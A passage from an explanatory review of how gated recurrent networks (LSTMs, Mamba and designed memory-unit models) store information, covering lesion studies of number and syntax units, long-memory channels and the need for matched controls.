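The forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1, and g is the candidate new content. No other unit's cell state appears in the equation. While the input gate is closed, the fraction of the content that survives is the product of the forget gate's values over those steps. A constant forget gate of 0.99 keeps 37% of the content after 100 steps, and a constant forget gate of 0.9 keeps 0.003%.

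The other units still matter because the network computes every gate from the current input and the previous outputs of the whole layer. Lesioning one unit can therefore change another unit's gates and make that other unit lose its content.

Mamba, a family of language models built on state space models, has a similar rule. Each of its channels has several state components, and each component decays separately:

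h(t) = exp(−λΔ(t)) h(t−1) + new input

Training fixes the decay rate λ, but Mamba computes a new step size Δ(t) for every token (a word or part of a word). The fraction of information that survives an interval is exp(−λ × the sum of the steps). *Sessa* (2026) concludes that Mamba can keep information over a long interval only if the step stays close to zero throughout. Keeping 70% over 100 tokens requires an average λΔ of at most 0.0036.

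Averaging a unit's gate values is a common shortcut for estimating how long it retains information. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) estimates timescales from each unit's mean forget gate and finds that more than 90% of the units in one language model had timescales below 10 steps. But the mean can be misleading. If a forget gate is 1 for 99 of 100 steps and 0 for the other, its mean is 0.99, but the unit retains nothing from before the step where the gate was 0.

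Even an exact figure for retention doesn't show what a unit stores or whether the output depends on it. A unit with its forget gate stuck at 1 and its input gate stuck at 0 keeps its starting value forever, so it carries no information about the sample. Another unit might keep the sample perfectly without affecting the output.

### Two units that carry singular and plural

The clearest case of single memory units in a trained network comes from subject-verb agreement. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to agree with "boys", not with the nearer noun "car". A network that reads one word at a time must therefore store whether the subject is singular or plural while it reads another noun. Here the subject is the sample, and the words between the subject and the verb are the delay.

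Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an English model with two layers of 650 LSTM units, trained only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. For each type of sentence, they made 600 examples per combination of singular and plural nouns, and counted the model as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the test.

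Removing single units consistently reduced accuracy to about chance in the harder sentences for only two units. Removing one lowered accuracy on sentences with plural subjects, and removing the other lowered it on sentences with singular subjects.

| Sentence beginning | Intact network | Without the plural unit | Without the singular unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car | 99.2% | falls by less than 10 points | falls by less than 10 points |
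| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | falls by less than 10 points | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | falls by less than 10 points |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | falls by less than 10 points |

The effect of removing a unit depended heavily on the test sentences. On natural sentences from a corpus, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. Testing only on these sentences would have missed the singular unit's role. Neither unit was needed in "the boy greets the guy", where nothing separates the subject from the verb.

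Lesioning a unit for the whole sentence doesn't show whether it stores the number, loads it or reads it out. Gate activity shows when the unit loads and stores it. When a subject of the matching number arrives, the unit's forget gate drops, clearing the old content, and its input gate opens. The forget gate then rises to nearly 1 and the input gate closes almost completely, so the cell state barely changes while "near the car" is processed. The two units' output weights also form separate groups for singular and plural verbs. Together with the lesions, this is very good evidence that the two units store the number and supply it to the output.

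### What controls the gates

To find what keeps the gates in position until the verb, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure. They trained a regression to predict, from the activity of all the units, how many phrases were still open at each word. The activity of one unit with a large weight in this regression stayed positive from the subject to the verb and then dropped abruptly, even when another verb came in between.

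The connections from this "syntax" unit to the two number units had weights 7 to 16 standard deviations from the average incoming weight. They pushed the forget gates toward 1 and the input gates toward 0. The syntax unit therefore protects the memory but does not store it, like unit 2 in the earlier four-unit example.

The evidence for this role is weaker than the evidence for the number units. Lesioning the whole group of syntax units reduced accuracy more than lesioning random groups of the same size in most sentences with an intervening noun. But when units were lesioned one at a time, losing the syntax unit did not reduce accuracy to chance. Other units presumably help control the gates.

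### Number information elsewhere in the network

Many other units also carry the subject's number for a while. Lakretz and colleagues trained a decoder on the network's activity at the subject, excluding the two number units, and tested it on later words in sentences where the two nouns differed in number. It worked for the next few words, but at the second noun its AUC fell to about zero. The decoder was almost always wrong there, rather than at chance, because the activity now reflected the second noun's number.

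They identified ten of these short-range units from their output weights. Lesioning all ten hurt performance on the easy sentences significantly more than lesioning random sets of ten units (1,000 sets were tested). So the network stored the same information both in a distributed form, which each new noun overwrote, and in a local form protected from overwriting.

Labelling units by their selectivity at the subject would put both kinds in one group. To separate them, a researcher has to measure selectivity after the second noun.

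Ranking units by retention would also have failed to find these units. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) measured timescales in the same LSTM by feeding it identical text after different beginnings and tracking how long each unit's activity continued to differ. The two number units had timescales of only about three words and ranked around 129th of 635 units. The syntax unit, at about seven words, ranked 64th. The number units probably had short timescales because they clear their content whenever a new subject arrives. They hold a number for as long as the sentence requires, which is usually a short time in ordinary text.

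### Twenty more networks, and a prediction

The result from one network might have been a fluke. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) repeated the search in an Italian model and in 19 others that differed from it only in their random starting weights. They ranked the units in each network by how much harm removing each one alone caused, then lesioned the top one, the top two and so on.

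When a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb, lesioning fewer than four units reduced every network's accuracy to chance, and average accuracy reached chance after two. Lesioning more units took accuracy below chance, because the networks then defaulted to the singular. In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit had the same pattern of gate activity as the English number units, but its coding varied. In seven networks it had positive values for one number and negative values for the other, so one unit encoded what the two English units encoded together. Gender agreement depended on similarly few units.

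Selecting units by how much harm their removal causes is biased, because some unit always comes out worst. The harm here was far too large for this bias to explain, but a stronger check is whether the mechanism predicts something new. Lakretz and colleagues reasoned that a store this small could hold only one grammatical number at a time. In "the keys that the man near the cars holds are old", the network has to carry the number of "keys" to "are" and, in the meantime, the number of "man" past "cars" to "holds". They predicted that it would get the inner verb, "holds", wrong.

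As predicted, the Italian network scored below chance on such inner verbs. Italian speakers also made more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one, but they stayed above chance, so they can't be relying only on a single store of this kind. The successful prediction is the best evidence that the labels describe a mechanism in the network, because a list of units that merely correlated with number could not have produced it.

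### Long-memory channels in Mamba

In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) started from retention and then tested its importance. They mainly studied Falcon Mamba 7B and used a smaller model, Mamba 1.4B, as a check. They gave the models lists of short statements, such as "Mike likes Todd. Henry likes Victor", followed by a prompt such as "Mike likes", which the model had to complete with the right name. Lists had 8 to 128 statements, with 50 lists for each position tested. Recall was best for statements near the beginning and end of the list and worst for those in the middle.

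Their definition of a long-memory channel has two thresholds. For each state component j of a channel, they multiplied together its decay factors over the whole list:

M_j = A_j(2) × A_j(3) × … × A_j(T)

Here A_j(t) is the factor exp(−λΔ(t)) from the update rule, and T is the last token before the prompt. A component passes if M_j is at least 0.7, which means at least 70% of its content from the first token would survive. A channel has long memory if more than 70% of its components pass. If a channel had 16 components, at least 12 would have to pass.

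These channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17. In the three layers with the most of these channels, Airlangga and colleagues set the channels' decay factors to zero at the first statement, which deleted whatever the channels were carrying. Recall of the first statement dropped sharply, but it stayed largely intact when they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen channels. Airlangga and colleagues show the size of the drop only in graphs. In Mamba 1.4B, the effect was largest with both thresholds lowered to 0.5. It was smaller for lists of 32 statements, perhaps because the intact model already recalled the first one poorly.

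The experiment shows that information in the long-memory channels reaches the answer, which could not be established just by showing that the channels retain it. The comparison with random channels is less informative than it looks because Airlangga and colleagues matched the two groups for number but don't report matching them for layer or activity. If the random channels came from all over the network, the difference might partly reflect the importance of the three layers.

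The intervention also favours the labelled channels. Suppose one channel has a decay factor of 0.95 at the first statement and another has 0.1. Setting both factors to zero removes 95% of the first channel's earlier content but only 10% of the second's, since the second would have lost the other 90% anyway. Most random channels will also have lost the first statement long before the prompt, with or without the intervention. Channels that keep early information were therefore almost certain to matter more for recalling it.

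The same step size also controls both how much a channel forgets and how much it takes in. A channel can therefore pass both thresholds because its steps are tiny, yet hardly respond to the statements at all. The step sizes depend on the input, but the labels come from a single input. Labeling the channels on one set of lists and testing them on another would help.

A better experiment would compare long-memory channels with others from the same layers whose states and outputs are about as large. An even better one would replace the long-memory channels' states with their states from a list that began "Mike likes Sara". If the model then answered "Sara" instead of "Todd", those channels would have to contain the name.

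### A stricter control in Mamba

Jiang and Zhang (2026) found in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* that matching can reverse the conclusion. They used a different gate-based label, which they gave to units whose step size rose at the start of the text but not at line breaks, punctuation or ordinary words. In Mamba-1, the original version, a unit was a single channel, and in Mamba-2 it was a "head", a group of channels that share one step size.

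The models had to retrieve a fact hidden in a text of 1,024 tokens. Jiang and Zhang silenced the labelled units, the same number of random units, or a matched set of unlabelled ones. The matched set had as many units in each layer as the labelled set and consisted of the unlabelled units with the largest average gate signals.

| Units silenced | Mamba-1, 2.8 billion parameters | Mamba-2, 2.7 billion parameters |
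|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 facts retrieved | 30 of 30 |
| Labelled | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Random | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Matched, unlabelled | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

With only the random control, the label would have looked equally successful in both models. The matched control shows that in Mamba-1, other units with strong gate signals were just as necessary as the labelled ones. Mamba 1.4B, one of the two models that Airlangga and colleagues used, is a Mamba-1 model. Their label picks out small steps rather than large ones, so this result doesn't refute theirs, but it shows that a random control of equal size is too weak for this kind of network.

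The label passed the stricter control in Mamba-2, but it didn't identify a unique set of heads. Jiang and Zhang chose a second set simply by how strongly the heads' gates responded, and it shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first. Silencing the second set harmed the prediction of the first words of a text at least as much as silencing the first set. When they removed the shared heads from both sets, in every comparison silencing at least one of the reduced sets still did significant harm.

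Input-dependent changes in the gate signal used to label the Mamba-2 heads had little effect on prediction. Disturbing the input-dependent part of the heads' step sizes changed the prediction loss by at most 0.16 nats, whereas silencing the heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. A gate can therefore be a useful marker for important units even when its moment-to-moment changes hardly matter. The heads may still need a gate, because the first intervention left each one with a default step size.

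As with single units, finding information in a whole state leaves open whether the model uses it. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, translated Mamba's states into the words the model was disposed to produce. In Mamba-2, an unstated intermediate step, such as an unnamed country whose language the question asks for, was easier to recover from the recurrent state than from the activity passed between layers. They then edited the models' internal activity to replace one concept with another. Changing the country from Brazil to Mexico, for example, should change the answer to "Spanish", but the edited models often answered with the new concept itself, "Mexico". The edit influenced the output, but the models didn't use the new concept for the next step of the reasoning.

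### Memory units built into the design

Some networks are designed with memory units, so we know where the memory is but not which unit holds what. Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut (2026), in *Dynamical Memory Transformer*, built a model whose only long-lasting store is a set of separate memory units. Each unit is a vector with its own gates, so it is more like a small layer than a hidden unit. A second part of the model reads all the memory units at every step to produce the output.

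A version with four memory units was trained on sentences that describe two scenes, and at the end it had to report the objects, colours and positions in both. Across five training runs, it got an average of 99.1% of sentences completely correct. In one run, the first unit updated mostly at position words, while the division of objects, colours and grammatical words among the other three was less clear.

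The roles switched between runs, so the unit that stored positions in one network might have a different number in the next. This is expected because the four units have the same design and differ only in their random starting weights. Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut therefore matched units across runs by what a decoder could read from each unit's final state. After this matching, positions were mainly in one unit, averaged over runs. Some of this agreement comes from the matching itself, because it pairs the most similar units.

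When Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut silenced the output of a single memory unit, accuracy dropped from 99.6% to somewhere between 1.7% and 26.1%, depending on which of the four they chose. The memory units don't feed into one another, so the damage must have occurred at the readout. However, the scores exaggerate how much each unit contributes, because a sentence counts as correct only if every detail is right. A model that lost only the positions would score close to zero. Separate scores for objects, colours and positions would show whether losing the "position" unit mainly harms positions.

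An even simpler gated network makes the location of the memory certain. van den Berg, Roelfsema and Bohte (2024), in *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn*, introduced RECOLLECT, in which each memory unit M has one gate k:

M(t) = k(t) M(t−1) + (1 − k(t)) C(t)

The gate k and the candidate value C depend only on the current input. The memory units are not connected to each other, so no unit can restore information that another has lost, and any information the network keeps from earlier inputs must be in the M values.

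Van den Berg and colleagues trained networks with seven memory units on a task also given to monkeys. The colour of a marker indicates whether to look toward a cue or away from it. The cue flashes on the left or right, and the subject must wait until the marker disappears before making the eye movement. All 20 networks learned the task. Some units resembled neurons in the monkeys' parietal cortex that fire for as long as the animal has to remember the cue. When the delay was varied from one to five steps, the memory units stayed active longer during longer delays and stopped at a signal that the trial was over.

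Because the network's design is transparent, it also shows how units can be mislabelled. During the delay, most of its units distinguished "look toward" trials from "look away" trials. The gates and candidate units have no memory, but the coloured marker was still visible, so they could be selective by responding to it. Once the marker disappeared, most memory units were still selective, but almost none of the gates were. An experimenter who recorded from this network without knowing its design would have to remove the marker to tell memory units from units that only respond to it.

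As with the storage units of Moody and colleagues, a unit's activity can match the recorded firing of neurons even if the brain produces that firing in a different way. Van den Berg and colleagues suggest that one of their units might correspond to a loop through several brain regions, in which case no single neuron would hold the memory.

### Why a few units mattered here and not in the reinforcement-learning agents

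Lin and colleagues found that lesioning time cells in their agents did about as much harm as lesioning random units. These agents were LSTMs too, so having a gate for each unit can't explain why Lakretz and colleagues found two crucial units. Gates let one unit hold a memory alone, but training can still spread the memory over many units.

One difference is how the studies searched. Lakretz and colleagues tested every unit individually, then looked for what the harmful lesions had in common. Lin and colleagues started from activity labels and averaged over many random groups of units so that a few very important units wouldn't dominate the result. Averaging is sensible for comparing labels, but it hides any such units.

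Suppose that one unit in an agent with 128 held the whole memory, and that losing it lowered accuracy from 100% to 50%. A random set of k units includes it with probability k/128, so the average accuracy would be

100 − 50k/128

This is 98% for five units and 75% for 64. The averaged curve would fall gradually, as if every unit contributed a little. Lin and colleagues' lesion curves therefore can't rule out a few crucial units. Their readout-only silencing is better evidence of a distributed code, because accuracy held up until they had silenced many units. If the output had depended on a single unit, the average would have started to fall when they silenced the first few.

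The tasks also differ in whether new input could overwrite the memory. The agents received no input during the delay, so a distributed trace of the sample could survive without protection. The language model had to carry a grammatical number past another noun with the opposite number. In sentences without such a noun, losing either number unit usually did little harm, so testing only those sentences would have made the network look as distributed as the agents. Competition for units may also matter, since a language model has to keep track of much besides grammatical number, while each agent had a single task.

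Labeling units by how long they retain information can work when few units qualify. *Slower is Better* (2021) modified the forget gate of a 128-unit LSTM to make content decay more slowly, and found that only a small group of units kept information through delays of 200 or 500 steps. Removing the units that reset latest lowered accuracy more than removing randomly chosen units. This comparison was fair because most of the network's units lacked the label.

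If the different search explains the result, lesioning the agents' 128 units one at a time should reveal a few whose loss severely impairs performance. If the easier, empty delay explains it, such units should appear only in agents trained with distracting stimuli between the sample and the choice.
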